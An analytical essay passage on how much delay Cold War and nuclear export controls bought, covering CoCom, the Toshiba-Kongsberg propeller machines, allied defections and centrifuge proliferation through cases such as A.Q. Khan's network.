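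Machine tools sold legally by an American firm, Bryant Grinder, probably mattered more. During détente, the Nixon administration allowed the firm to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. Missile guidance systems depend on gyroscopes, and rough bearings make a gyroscope drift, so the missile lands further from its target. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the sale likely helped the Soviet Union improve its guidance systems. The National Academies panel noted that others had cited the grinders as an example of keystone equipment. A missile force needs far fewer precision bearings than a car industry does, so even a modest number of grinders could supply it for years.

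The evidence supports only "likely." Measuring the sale's effect in years of delay would require knowing when Soviet industry would have made good enough bearings itself or bought a comparable grinder elsewhere, and nobody has established either date. The administration also approved the sale, so it shows what a regime can lose through its own licensing, even with perfect customs enforcement.

Targets could also buy keystone equipment when no rule covered it. In 1982 the Soviet Union asked Consarc, a British subsidiary of an American firm, to sell it a plant for making carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant material used in the nose cones of warheads. The British government approved the contract in 1983, and CoCom's rules did not prohibit the export. Two members of Congress, John Dingell and Thomas Bliley, later said that carbon-carbon made nuclear warheads "significantly more accurate", according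 to an article in Current News' *Technology Security* (1988), a Pentagon collection of press reports. Dingell and Bliley said shipments had continued after officials understood their importance, and blamed quarrels among American agencies.

### Did Toshiba's machines quieten Soviet submarines?

By most accounts, the most damaging diversion of the 1980s was the sale of machines for making ship propellers. The propeller is one of the main sources of a submarine's noise. If its blades create sudden changes of pressure, bubbles form and collapse noisily, and the blades produce a regular beat as they cut through the hull's wake. Smoother, more precisely shaped blades reduce both sounds, but making them takes a milling machine that can move its cutting tool along many axes at once.

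CoCom barred the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc (King's College London, *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*). In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four nine-axis machines. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, agreed to supply the computers that controlled them. The sellers told their governments that the machines had only two axes and were going to a civilian plant in Leningrad (Wrubel 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). Some of the equipment went to a naval shipyard in the city. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold four more propeller machines, with five axes.

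American officials made large claims about the damage. One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years, and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion over the next fifteen to twenty years to compensate. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO could previously detect Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and could now detect them only from 10. The 1991 National Academies panel accepted that the machines had let the Soviet navy mass-produce quiet propellers, and that this had substantially reduced the American ability to track its vessels.

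The dates do not support the larger claims. In December 1987 Defense News (reprinted in Current News) pointed out that the first of four quieter classes of Soviet submarine had appeared in 1978. Toshiba delivered and installed its machines between 1982 and 1984. Two of the other classes, known in the West as Sierra and Mike, had been launched by 1983, too early to have carried the new propellers. At most, the machines could have made propellers for some of the later Victor III submarines, a class that entered service between 1978 and 1985, and for the Akula class, which began entering service in 1985.

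Much of this reasoning came from Hitori Kumagai, a former Moscow manager of the Japanese trading firm that arranged the sale, who exposed it to CoCom. Kumagai doubted, but did not rule out, that the machines had produced high-performance submarine propellers before 1985. They could mill 48 propellers a year, enough to have refitted nearly half the Soviet submarine fleet by late 1987. Yet American data that Kumagai cited showed that only about ten submarines of the newest classes had become quieter since their launch. Having worked for the trading firm, Kumagai had a reason to play down the harm, but the launch dates do not depend on Kumagai's word.

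A later American assessment weakens the claim further. Wrubel notes that officials first assumed the nine-axis machines made the submarine propellers, but later believed that the five-axis machines made them and the nine-axis machines made propellers for aircraft carriers. Toshiba exported the five-axis machines only in 1984, so if the later view is correct, the sale had even less time to affect submarines then in service.

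Other causes can account for the earlier quieting of Soviet submarines. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold secrets to the Soviet Union for nearly two decades until 1985. They showed Soviet commanders how well the US Navy could follow their submarines by propeller noise. The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III* credits his spy ring with the quieter design of that class. American naval experts also pointed to sound-absorbing hull coatings and more precisely machined engines, which had nothing to do with Toshiba's machines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company claimed that the Soviet Union already had French submarine equipment.

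The Walker spying and the Toshiba sale are compatible explanations for the quieter Soviet submarines. Wrubel describes the spying as the reason Soviet buyers sought the machines. Most likely, Walker revealed the noise problem, Soviet designers began to solve it in the 1970s with their own methods, and the imported machines then let shipyards make good propellers faster and more consistently. Kumagai also thought the real danger was that the machines would shorten the time needed to make propellers. If this sequence is right, the sale may have given much of the fleet quiet propellers a few years sooner, but it did not start the quieting.

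Several of those who publicised the case had reasons to exaggerate. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA analyst in the agency's own journal, many Defense Department officials leaked the intelligence to argue for sharp increases in submarine spending. Some in Congress used it to stoke anger at Japan over the trade deficit. The analyst had no doubt that the sale had taken place, and the evidence had even convinced a senior Defense official who had insisted that Kongsberg had done nothing wrong. But Defense News found that, despite many cryptic statements and classified briefings, nobody had published evidence that the sale had made the new submarine classes quieter.

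### When a few units are enough

The cases suggest that smuggling can defeat a denial regime if the target needs only a few units, but mostly raises the target's costs if it needs thousands. The relevant number is how many units the target needs for a useful military effect, which may be small even if the final product is numerous. Eight machines for making propellers could serve hundreds of submarines, while eight smuggled chips can serve only a few devices unless a factory can copy them.

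| Goods | What reached the Soviet Union | How much the quantity could do | Likely effect on the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX computers, 1983 | Part of a shipment of seven | Help design chips that factories still had to make | Small |
| Bryant grinders | Machines sold with American approval | Make bearings for many missiles | Possibly years, but unmeasured |
| Toshiba–Kongsberg machines | Eight | Mill dozens of propellers a year | Perhaps a few years for the wider fleet, none for the first quiet classes |
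| Chipmaking equipment | More than 2,500 pieces over about a decade | Equip many factories | Shortened, with a large gap remaining |
| Finished chips | Perhaps 100 million a year | Fill equipment only as long as shipments continued | Lower for priority uses |

A single sample helps much less when the hard part is manufacturing. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that they kept its number in the name of their own version. The Department of Defense expected such copying to become much harder as chips gained hundreds of thousands of connections and needed more complex processing. The Academies' panel thought copying dense chips was already generally unproductive, because engineers could learn little from a finished chip about how it was made. By contrast, Soviet agencies acquired an American memory-chip tester that factories could use directly and engineers could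 copy. Copying it saved several hundred person-years of work.

Even the owner of a keystone machine still depends partly on its supplier. The Soviet buyers of the propeller machines signed contracts for service and spare parts, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install them. Wrubel reports that after the scandal, Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and ended software and hardware support for equipment it had delivered. Such a cut-off can shorten a machine's useful life or make it less precise, though there is no evidence of how much this one harmed the Soviet shipyards.

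How much smuggling helps a target also depends on how many units it needs compared with how many the world sells. The National Academies panel considered a complete embargo impossible except for very expensive items that exist in small quantities, such as supercomputers. If only a few dozen exist, each has a known buyer and officials can watch them all, so they are comparatively easy to guard, though losing one is dangerous. Goods that a target needs in bulk are harder to smuggle in large enough numbers, but if firms sell millions of them each year, a buyer willing to pay middlemen can often collect enough. The same comparison matters for smuggled AI chips.

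Russia needs ordinary parts in large numbers for its war in Ukraine. After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners banned most sales of chips to Russia. Ukrainian investigators kept finding Western-branded chips in the wreckage of Russian missiles and drones, including weapons built after the bans began. Traders in mainland China and Hong Kong supplied many of these chips, and others came through countries such as Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Many were common commercial parts. Russian buyers paid more for them than before the war, but a missile needs few enough chips that higher prices add little to its total cost. Russia raised its missile production despite the bans. The bans may still have limited output, since Moscow was also spending far more on weapons and might have built even more missiles with free access to parts.

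## What happened when allies would not go along?

CoCom's rules also failed when member governments or their firms sold what the committee meant to withhold. Because the committee could not force its members to comply, an embargo lasted only as long as most of them thought it worthwhile.

### Why partners defect

Each country that joins an embargo loses sales. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, but the Soviet Union was a major customer for certain firms. American aid at first outweighed these losses. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* shows that the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in 1949, when Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the aid had fallen to about $2.0 billion and the trade had grown to about $2.5 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951,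 Washington could cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. It never did so, and the threat weakened as the aid shrank.

Partners also tended to see a smaller threat than Washington did. In 1979 officials in West Germany, France and Japan told the Office of Technology Assessment that they would restrict arms exports even without CoCom. They were much less convinced of the need to restrict dual-use goods, and some French officials called the committee a relic of the Cold War.

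The same officials argued that if they refused to sell, the Soviet Union would buy the equivalent from a rival. They had a recent example. In July 1978 President Carter stopped the American firm Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, and the contract went to a French firm. Carter reversed the decision nine months later. When every government reasons this way, each sells because it expects the others to, even if all would prefer that nobody did.

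### The China differential, 1952–1957

ChinCom had administered extra restrictions on China, known as the China differential, since 1952. The differential grew in August 1954, when members cut the Soviet list by about a third without a matching cut for China. The fighting in Korea had ended a year earlier, and traders in Britain, France, Japan and West Germany wanted the Chinese market back.

The differential did little to keep goods out of China, because the Soviet bloc could buy them legally and pass them on. According to the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Differential International Trade Controls on Communist China* (1955), more than 100,000 tons of controlled Western goods, including over a quarter of China's iron and steel imports, reached China through the bloc's European ports in 1954.

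The controls cost China money. Western ships could not carry listed goods there, so crude oil and other cargo travelled overland at much higher cost. The CIA estimated the extra transport cost at $29–35 million in 1955 and the premiums China paid some suppliers at $8 million. Together these equalled roughly an eighth of China's recorded imports from non-communist countries. The CIA thought delays to urgent goods had done minor harm to production, and it expected the costs to fall as the bloc acquired more ships. It concluded that the differential would not significantly slow China's development, which implies that it caused almost no delay for most goods.

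ChinCom's members began to defect by using its own exceptions procedure, which for some items required them only to report a sale afterwards. Kalijarvi (1957) told the secretary of state in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)* that exceptions had risen from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. China's recorded imports of metals and machinery doubled in 1956.

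On 7 May 1957 France proposed a plan that would have ended the differential within a year. The United States offered to lift controls on many items if members tightened them on the rest. Most members, including the United States, accepted a later compromise, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. On 30 May the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, announced that Britain would apply the same lists to China and the Soviet bloc. Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that Lloyd expected most other members to follow. The opposition mainly complained that the talks had taken more than three years. In June President Eisenhower told reporters that he saw little advantage in keeping the differential. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, Macmillan thanked Eisenhower for helping to keep Congress and the press calm.

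China gained little new technology from the collapse of the differential, the extra controls that applied to it but not to the Soviet Union. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) estimated that China would save about $35 million a year in transport and premium prices but gain little access to goods it could not already get through other countries. Items that CoCom also denied to the Soviet Union stayed under embargo. The differential might have mattered more had it lasted, because China's route through the Soviet bloc depended on Moscow's goodwill, and the two governments fell out around 1960.

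The United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971. The CIA judged that China could buy virtually any American product elsewhere, so the embargo mainly closed a market to Chinese exporters.

CoCom tried a milder differential in 1969, simplifying licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but not for China in the hope of hindering Chinese nuclear tests. Gong (2025) recounts in *Computers for China* that members competed to sell to China while cooperating to loosen the rules. By March 1975 they had ended the special treatment for every item except computers.

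### Exceptions and the French milling machines

By the 1970s members seldom needed to defy CoCom, because they could ask for an exception and nearly always got one. *Hard Then, Harder Now* puts exceptions in the thousands each year. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives lower figures, with 1,646 approvals in 1975 and 836 in 1977. The total value of approved sales still rose over those two years, because the average sale grew from about $110,000 to about $260,000.

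Exceptions are weak evidence that allies defected, since any member could have blocked them. They probably did more harm by changing what members expected of one another. European officials accused the United States of hypocrisy for lecturing them about vigilance while requesting the most exceptions.

A French sale of milling machines during détente broke CoCom's rules. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Paris later defended the sale by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits, that détente had been "in vogue", and that CoCom "did not work very well". Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests for similar equipment, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling.

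The French sale gave Soviet industry some of the capability CoCom meant to deny, though nobody has established how much. It also makes Toshiba less to blame, because Soviet buyers could have gone back to the French if Toshiba had refused again. The denial might then have lasted only as long as it took to negotiate another contract.

### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

Washington had tried to stop a Soviet pipeline before. In November 1962 it persuaded NATO to ban sales of large-diameter steel pipe, which the Soviet Union needed for its Friendship oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It went through NATO rather than CoCom because it knew that Britain would not agree to a ban there. West Germany forced its firms to cancel signed contracts, while Britain, Italy and Japan went on selling. The Soviet Union increased its own pipe production, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that the embargo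 delayed the pipeline by only a year. Few cases have such a direct estimate of the delay an embargo caused.

In the early 1980s Western European firms agreed to supply equipment for a much larger pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration barred American firms from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 it extended the ban to American firms' foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that built equipment under American licences.

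European governments told their firms to ignore the ban and fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Reagan, complained that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The British government ordered John Brown Engineering, a Scottish firm that built gas turbines with General Electric components, to ship them. Gong describes how the same firm had obtained American permission in 1971 before it signed a contract to sell such turbines to China. Washington wanted more trade with China at the time and promised an answer within two weeks, so approval was likely and the American re-export rules were much easier for an ally to accept.

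Washington penalised several European firms, then withdrew the sanctions in November 1982. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes a judgement that the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected". The pipeline began supplying Western Europe around the start of 1984, about when the contracts required, so any delay probably lasted only months.

The pipeline ban was closer to a sanction than to technology denial, because it punished the Soviet Union over Poland and covered equipment of little direct military use. The 1987 National Academies panel found that allies resented such measures far more than the strategic embargo. In *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, the panel reported that CoCom had grown stronger during the same years. After the invasion of Afghanistan, members had agreed to allow the Soviet Union no exceptions on items under the general embargo. In January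 1982 they held their first ministerial meeting in 25 years, and by 1985 they had added some machine tools, robotics and chipmaking equipment to the list. The panel's confidence in CoCom now seems a little too high, since the Toshiba scandal became public a few months after it reported.

### Satellites without American parts

The United States restricted commercial satellite exports without its allies from the start. Chinese rockets had launched American-built satellites during the 1990s, and members of Congress feared that, while investigating failed launches, American companies had helped Chinese engineers improve their missiles. A defence law moved commercial satellites onto the US munitions list in March 1999, so a television satellite then needed the same kind of export licence as a weapon. American re-export rules also required European manufacturers to get US permission before sending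 China a satellite that contained American parts.

American manufacturers lost a large share of the world market, although estimates of the loss differ:

| Source | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hard Then, Harder Now* | 63 percent in 1998 | 41 percent in 2005 | 22 points |
| Merton | 73 percent in 1995 | 25 percent in 2005 | 48 points |

The two estimates for 2005 are too far apart to measure the same thing, and one may count satellites while the other counts revenue. The estimate that starts in 1998 is the better test of the law, because Merton's period includes four years before the law applied. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, since the market for communications satellites slumped after 2000 and European manufacturers were already strong competitors. Merton puts the later American share at about 50 percent and credits the recovery to policies that encouraged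 commercial space companies.

European firms responded by replacing American parts. James Lewis writes in an opinion article for the think tank CEPA that the European Union subsidised its own component makers and that smaller American suppliers left the business. Manufacturers advertised their satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no parts controlled under ITAR, the American arms-export regulations. The company now called Thales Alenia Space built one for a Hong Kong operator, and a Chinese rocket launched it in 2005.

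The controls show little sign of having slowed Chinese rocketry. Lewis says that China "simply moved on" with its Long March rockets, which are now among the world's most successful. China also put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003. The effect on satellites is less clear. The first two built on China's new large communications design, launched in 2006 and 2007, both failed in orbit. Better access to American parts and advice might have helped, but new designs often fail. China's later success does not prove that the controls had no effect, because it might have succeeded sooner without them. Nobody has estimated the delay, though the cost to American industry is fairly clear.

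### Where denial held

Allies kept to some controls for years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* judges that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo of militarily significant goods. The Jamestown Foundation paper adds that CoCom succeeded partly because the Soviet Union and China chose to trade little with the West, which left fewer sales to police.

Commercial rivalry sometimes helped enforcement too. West German and French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that their firms watched competitors for illegal sales and were wary of selling the Soviet Union technology that might turn it into a rival.

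American re-export rules also forced some foreign firms to comply. Much French technology was of American origin, and its makers often needed American licences to sell it. Thales Alenia Space dropped its "ITAR-free" satellites around 2013, after parts from an American supplier turned out to be controlled. More recently, the Dutch government agreed to limit exports of chipmaking machines to China only "under significant duress", according to a former Biden administration official quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

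The National Academies panel found that foreign-owned businesses in CoCom countries often ignored the requirement to ask for American permission, especially when the American parts were minor or no longer identifiable. Re-export rules seem to work best when a product contains an American part that its maker cannot hide or replace. The satellite case shows that these rules also give the maker a reason to find a replacement.

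### Do growing lists drive allies away?

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue that control lists tend to grow even when governments intend to keep them short. Civilian industry supports military power, so officials keep finding other goods that matter militarily. Governments also use controls to punish bad behaviour, and politicians attack each other for being too lenient. A longer list is harder to enforce and requires partners to give up more trade, which encourages them to defect. Lind and Mastanduno see the same pattern in the American chip controls, which Washington widened in 2023 and again in 2024.

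The number of items on CoCom's embargo list does not fit the argument well:

| Date | Items | Allied behaviour at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 1952 | 285 | Broad cooperation during the Korean War |
| August 1954 | 170 | Growing pressure to relax the controls on China |
| July 1958 | 118 | Start of the narrow embargo |
| August 1965 | 161 | Embargo still holding reasonably well |
| March 1976 | 149 | Many exceptions and some open violations |

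CoCom's list grew by more than a third during the period when CoCom supposedly worked best, and it shrank slightly as discipline weakened. Members accepted the longest list when they feared a wider war and depended on American aid. In 1957 they rebelled against the China differential, the extra controls on exports to China, which had widened because the Soviet list had become shorter.

A control list can become broader in practice even if nothing is added to it. If it bans computers above a certain speed, it will cover ordinary office machines within a few years unless officials keep raising the limit. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that, as *The Economist* put it, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places". CoCom's members argued over computer limits for ten years before they agreed to stop controlling the less powerful machines.

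The unanimity rule made this worse, because a single member could block the removal of an item from the list. The National Academies panel thought that members then claimed to support controls they no longer believed in, but undermined them by enforcing them loosely. Officials in Europe and Asia told the panel that the list had become too long to enforce.

The argument is therefore stronger if growth means extending controls beyond what partners consider dangerous, regardless of the number of items. The pipeline ban fits this definition because Washington was trying to block goods that its allies had never agreed to withhold. The satellite rules fit because they treated ordinary commercial products as weapons, and the China differential fits because by 1957 several allies saw no reason to treat China more harshly than the Soviet Union. The French milling machines fit less well. CoCom had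 good military reasons to control them, since they were useful for making quiet propellers, but France sold them anyway. A shorter list might not have prevented that sale.

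## How much time did nuclear supply controls buy?

CoCom's members quarrelled mostly over machine tools and computers. Denial seemed more likely to work for nuclear weapons, since hardly any government wanted other countries to have them. The United States began trying to keep the bomb to itself in 1946, three years before CoCom existed, and one of the first countries it cut off was Britain, its wartime partner.

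### Three early bombs

Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project* describes the wartime bomb project as an Anglo-American effort. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then restricted collaboration with Britain and Canada. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) counts this among Washington's first unilateral steps against the spread of the bomb. By then British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them, including William Penney, who later led the British project, knew firsthand how the plutonium bomb worked. They knew much less about making plutonium on a large scale because they had not worked at the American production reactors.

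In January 1947 the British government decided to build a bomb, and it tested one in October 1952. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) gives a longer average, about seven years, for the seven countries that began weapons projects before 1970. Britain would have needed its own reactors and plutonium plant even with full American help, so a reasonable guess is that the lack of that help delayed its bomb by a year or two.

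Western governments tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by the CIA historian Donald Steury (2005), an Anglo-American trust took control of uranium sources outside the United States, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing the metal. Steury credits the equipment restrictions to CoCom from April 1946, but that is too early for CoCom, so they were presumably national controls. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium, compared with at least 50 percent in high-grade ore.

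CIA analysts assumed that denial was working. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, they gave the same date again three days before President Truman announced the test that September.

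The analysts had evidence that the Soviet project did not lack uranium. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium was extracting uranium metal from ore, and it was enough to produce up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts instead trusted their prewar geological surveys, which showed too little ore. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals by 1946.

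The analysts therefore overrated the effect of the denial by nearly four years, but that error doesn't measure how much time it bought. Steury accepts that the poor ore was a real handicap. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a contemporary American report, also mentions that top Soviet leaders were very worried in mid-1947 about the slow progress. But spies had supplied the American plutonium design, German specialists were producing uranium near Moscow, and Soviet physicists knew that a bomb would work. The project took about four years at full scale, compared with three for the American one, so a long delay is unlikely unless Soviet engineers with good ore could have worked much faster than the Americans.

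| Country | Full-scale effort began | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | July 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | Just under 6 |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | Nearly 10 |

The Soviet Union's refusal to give China a sample bomb probably delayed a Chinese arsenal by much less than the five years between the refusal and China's first test in 1964. Moscow promised the bomb and its technical data in 1957 but broke the promise in June 1959 and withdrew its advisers in 1960. By then it had supplied plans and equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which Chinese engineers finished and used to make the uranium for the test. A sample bomb would have given China its first weapon years earlier, but China needed Lanzhou to build an arsenal either way.

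### The spinning cylinder

The Lanzhou plant enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. According to a description quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025), the first such plant, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Few countries could afford a plant like this, and it would have been hard to hide.

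The gas centrifuge does the same job on a far smaller scale. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into a thin spinning cylinder whose wall moves at 300 metres a second or more. The heavier uranium-238 concentrates near the wall, leaving the gas near the centre very slightly richer in uranium-235. Operators therefore connect hundreds or thousands of centrifuges in a cascade, each passing its richer gas to the next.

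American scientists largely abandoned the centrifuge during the Second World War (Wellerstein 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). Captured German and Austrian specialists in the Soviet Union, including the engineer Gernot Zippe, then developed a simple version that worked. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* repeats an estimate that German work on centrifuges and other nuclear technology sped up the Soviet weapons effort by as much as five to ten years. That estimate cannot be right for the first Soviet bomb, which took four years and used plutonium. Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956, rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia, and described it in an unclassified report in July 1960. The director of Iraq's centrifuge programme later obtained a copy through an Italian on the original distribution list.

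The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* shows that in 1960 the U.S. commission's staff recommended secrecy, safeguards on centrifuge exports and controls on uranium trade, although they knew that secrecy could protect only the latest advances. According to the Archive, one study from the time estimated that a non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt would need about eight years and help from a more advanced country.

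### Kemp's count

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT who once advised the State Department, presents the main challenge to supply controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. In the passage Milan quotes, he writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million.

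Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, and that several others could have done the same. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Either figure is about two thirds. Australia's programme began with one chemical engineer and one mechanical engineer and had at most six researchers in its first three years. Where the dates are certain, a basic machine seems to have taken roughly one to two years to develop, but there are too few cases to predict how long the next country would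 need.

Kemp concludes that the technical barrier gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. If so, supply controls would have delayed a competent country only briefly, at least for the centrifuge itself.

Kemp's short development times apply to the first working centrifuge, and producing a useful quantity takes longer. One bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment, and Iran's first-generation machine produces a little under one unit a year. A plant that makes one bomb's worth a year therefore needs five or six thousand machines running together for months without breaking. A 1960 study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, identified connecting large numbers of machines as an important part of the time a plant would take.

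Many of the countries that built centrifuges on their own were rich and under no embargo, such as Italy, Sweden and Australia. Dutch engineers who needed stronger aluminium early on bought it in Switzerland. A poor state under suspicion might not find a seller, and it has to hide its work. Kemp's argument that such a state could succeed depends more on the machine's simplicity, and on once-secret American and British studies that reached a similar view, than on the list of past successes.

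Kemp would keep the controls because they force a state to develop the technology itself and spend time fixing faults, and because they limit its access to high-performance centrifuges.

### Steel, carbon fibre and A.Q. Khan

Faster centrifuges need stronger rotors. These can be made from very strong aluminium, maraging steel (a nickel alloy) or carbon fibre, and export lists restrict all three above set levels of strength. Iran's first machine, the IR-1, uses aluminium tubes joined by thin maraging steel bellows. Iran told international inspectors that it had switched to carbon fibre for a later model because its workshops could not make the steel rotors. In 2014, only about 1,000 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges were the more powerful IR-2m type. Outside analysts suspected that Iran could not import enough carbon fibre and maraging steel to build more. If they were right, the controls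 kept Iran on slower machines for years. But Iran was also negotiating limits on its programme by then, and nobody outside the country has shown whether the controls or the negotiations mattered more.

Better centrifuges would also have made it easier for Iran to hide enrichment. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* notes that more powerful machines make secret enrichment plants smaller and harder to find.

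Iraq's engineers also struggled with steel rotors, and obtained carbon-fibre rotors and advice from German specialists. Hymans mostly blames management, particularly Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who took over the programme in the mid-1980s. In 1987 Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The engineer thought it would take two years but said one for fear of displeasing Kamel, who ordered it done in 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War were shocked by the number of large, well-equipped secret facilities, which suggests that export controls had not kept out much of what Iraq needed.

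Pakistan avoided much of the development work by using stolen centrifuge designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took them in the 1970s while working for Urenco, the British-German-Dutch enrichment company. Pakistani engineers turned them into two models, the P-1 and P-2. Pakistan also bought parts in Western Europe, often before export lists covered them. It tested its first weapons in 1998, though by most accounts it could have built one about a decade earlier. Perkovich, in *Could Anything Be Done to Stop Them?*, finds no single covert action or policy decision that would have made Pakistan abandon the bomb.

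Khan then became a supplier. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) reports that Khan's network offered Iran 2,000 P-1 centrifuges in 1987, but Iran bought only a few. In the 1990s the network sold Libya a 6,000-centrifuge plant, a factory for making more centrifuges, and a weapon design. Most of the companies that supplied parts did not know their purpose. The Acronym Institute names North Korea as a third customer, and reports that Pakistani nuclear technology may have been on offer for fifteen years before the first news stories about it in 2002.

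The network's sales are a problem for both sides of the argument. They show that a determined seller could get around the controls for years. But if a basic centrifuge were as easy to build as Kemp argues, fewer governments would probably have paid so much for one. The buyers either thought that buying would save time or doubted that their own engineers could do the work.

Buying nuclear technology did not always save time. Iran first enriched uranium in a cascade in 2006, nearly two decades after Khan's first offer. Libya could not assemble its purchases and make them work, according to an American government report that Hymans quotes, and inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Libya had very little absorptive capacity, a term also used for Soviet industry. Kemp agrees that weak institutions limited Libya, and possibly Iraq, and adds that technology controls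 can make such weaknesses worse.

Analysts disagree over whether the controls still constrain North Korea. According to SpaceDaily's *US think tank disputes NKorea nuclear progress report*, Kemp and the analyst Joshua Pollack concluded that North Korea could probably make key centrifuge components itself, and that export controls, sanctions and interdictions had "probably reached" the limit of their effectiveness. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, replied that North Korea had recently imported restricted goods from China.

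### Did the suppliers' cartel work?

In the 1950s and 1960s a buyer could play nuclear suppliers against one another. Washington made an exception to its secrecy for India in 1948 because it feared that France and others would win the Indian market. Canada, Norway, Sweden and other countries were also willing to sell, regardless of what the superpowers thought. Washington concluded that it could not stop the trade and decided to shape it instead. In 1953 it launched Atoms for Peace, which offered nuclear help to countries that gave up the bomb. India signed up in 1955 and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

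Gheorghe argues that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States and the Soviet Union built together from 1975, closed this route. Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Sales of these plants, which matter most for weapons, were largely unrestricted until 1974. After that, sales were rare and came with strict safeguards. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one since then. Gheorghe believes that without the group, many of the countries seeking the bomb or the ability to build one in the late 1970s would have succeeded.

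According to Hymans, the treaty system's export controls and inspections became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, when suppliers extended their control lists and began to enforce them seriously. But weapons projects had started to slow down at least twenty years earlier. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. By 2012, three of the ten that began later had succeeded, in about 17 years on average; six had failed, and Iran's was still running.

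The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gheorghe counts only sales of whole facilities, so the data omit the parts that Khan and Iraq's buyers bought. The cartel probably did end the sale of complete plants from the mid-1970s, while parts moved fairly freely until the 1990s. Denying whole plants sets a buyer back more if it is bad at assembling parts. The Group also never controlled every seller. In *Beyond Nonproliferation*, Ellis (2001) found that the usual controls had little effect on suppliers such as Russia, China and North Korea, though they could sometimes slow a weapons programme or raise its cost.

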